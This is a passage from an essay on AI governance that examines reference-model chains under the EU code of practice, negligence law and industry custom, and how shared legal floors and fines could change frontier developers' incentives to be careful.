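The bigger danger is the one that arose with medical devices. Models already on the market when the code appeared can serve as reference models without having gone through its risk assessment, much as devices from before 1976 did in the United States. The code excludes a model if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but it doesn't clearly rule out chains of comparisons. If each new model scored 2 percent higher than the last and then became the next reference, the tenth would score about 22 percent higher than the original. Newer reference models must have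 completed the full risk assessment, which provides some protection, but most models in the chain could go without outside evaluation.

### Negligence and industry custom

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other legal duties in place, including the duty to take reasonable care. American courts have long had to decide what this duty means when a whole industry is careless.

The best-known case is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals court decision. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, which could have warned them of the weather. Tug owners did not generally supply radios, although reliable sets were available at small cost. Judge Learned Hand held that the lack of a general custom was no defence, because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts therefore treat custom as evidence of reasonable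 care, but not as conclusive.

Hand later described a person as negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Expected harm is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from Alder's model from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss from $100 million a year to $10 million. If it costs $50 million a year, Alder should use it, even if Birch uses nothing like it.

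Birch's behaviour still matters as evidence. Alder will struggle to argue that the safeguard is impractical if Birch already uses it. The argument is stronger if no company uses the safeguard, but it may still fail. Negligence law therefore takes rivals' conduct into account, though that conduct doesn't ultimately determine the standard. The European code could also become evidence of custom outside Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code, as a minimum standard of practice, may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

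In theory, this answers the argument that everyone else is just as reckless, but courts usually act only after someone has been hurt. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so a developer worth $1 trillion would lose no more in a $10 trillion disaster than in a $1 trillion one. A claimant would also have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that negligence law would leave much of the catastrophic risk from AI uncovered for reasons like these. He proposed holding developers liable for some harms even if they had been careful, and awarding punitive damages for the risk of disasters too large to compensate.

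### A common legal floor

A law that bound every frontier developer could remove much of the reason for relative commitments. In the earlier game, Alder gets 3 points if it and Birch are both careful, 2 if only Birch is, 1 if both are fast and 0 if only Alder is careful. If a law required care and fined a fast developer more than 1 point, Alder would do better by being careful whatever Birch did. The same fine would also make care the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where Alder gets 4 points for being fast while Birch is careful.

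Whether a fine changes Alder's choice depends on its size and likelihood. Suppose one point is worth $500 million to Alder. A $1 million fine then equals 0.002 points, and Alder still does better by being fast unless it thinks Birch has at least about a one in two chance of being careful. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 1.2 points, which is enough to make being careful the better choice if the fine is certain. If Alder expects an even chance of being fined, it does better by being careful once it thinks Birch has more than a one in five chance of being careful.

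A law that applied to all competitors would also make conditional commitments more useful. If it raised each of five competitors' chance of meeting the standard from 80 to 98 percent, the chance that all five met it would rise from about 33 to about 90 percent.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei added that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from negligence claims. Mowshowitz agreed with both and considered liability vital but insufficient.

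The first three elements are mostly procedures. The last two could set fixed limits, depending on how lawmakers wrote them. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Anthropic has also called for governments to be able to stop a release. That would change more than another reporting duty would, because the company that benefits from a release would no longer make the final decision about whether it was safe enough.

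The White House accord of September 2026 is the closest thing so far to a national minimum standard. Six companies accepted the same terms at the same time, so each had some reason to expect the others to be careful. But the accord is only "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure, but the accord would not stop it from keeping any advantage it had gained.

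### Foreign rivals, weak floors and old rules

An American law can't bind a Chinese developer that trains and uses its models at home. A state or the EU can regulate foreign models that people use in its territory, but that does little about a model a foreign army keeps to itself. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, a rule that delayed every American company by three months would use up a quarter to a half of it. The United States could accept that delay once, but repeating it with every new model would be much harder.

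Foreign rivals also affect how much security developers need. Anthropic recommends that developers protect their most dangerous models against the strongest likely attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies under the same regime would not have to protect their model weights from each other, but they would still have to protect those weights from hostile states.

A floor can also be too low. A federal law as light as SB 53 would do almost nothing to solve the collective action problem, since each developer could write its own standard. It could make things worse if it overrode stronger state laws. Anthropic argues that Congress should not displace state law unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and then only for the specific functions that regime takes over. This condition is sensible, although the companies that must comply will also lobby over what counts as rigorous.

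Fixed legal thresholds become outdated quickly when training methods keep improving. If those methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations two years later, and SB 53 would not count the new model as a frontier model. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations could instead cover too many models. The chairs of the EU's code wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

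Lawmakers can update the numbers in a fixed standard. California's technology department must review the definitions in the state's frontier AI law every year from 2027, though only the legislature can change them. The chairs of the European code recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

A standard such as "state of the art" changes as practice changes, but someone still has to decide what it means. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the AI Act and the code leave open what makes a practice state of the art. It recommends a continuing process involving a broad range of experts. If regulators leave the question to the companies, the legal standard could drift just as a voluntary one could.
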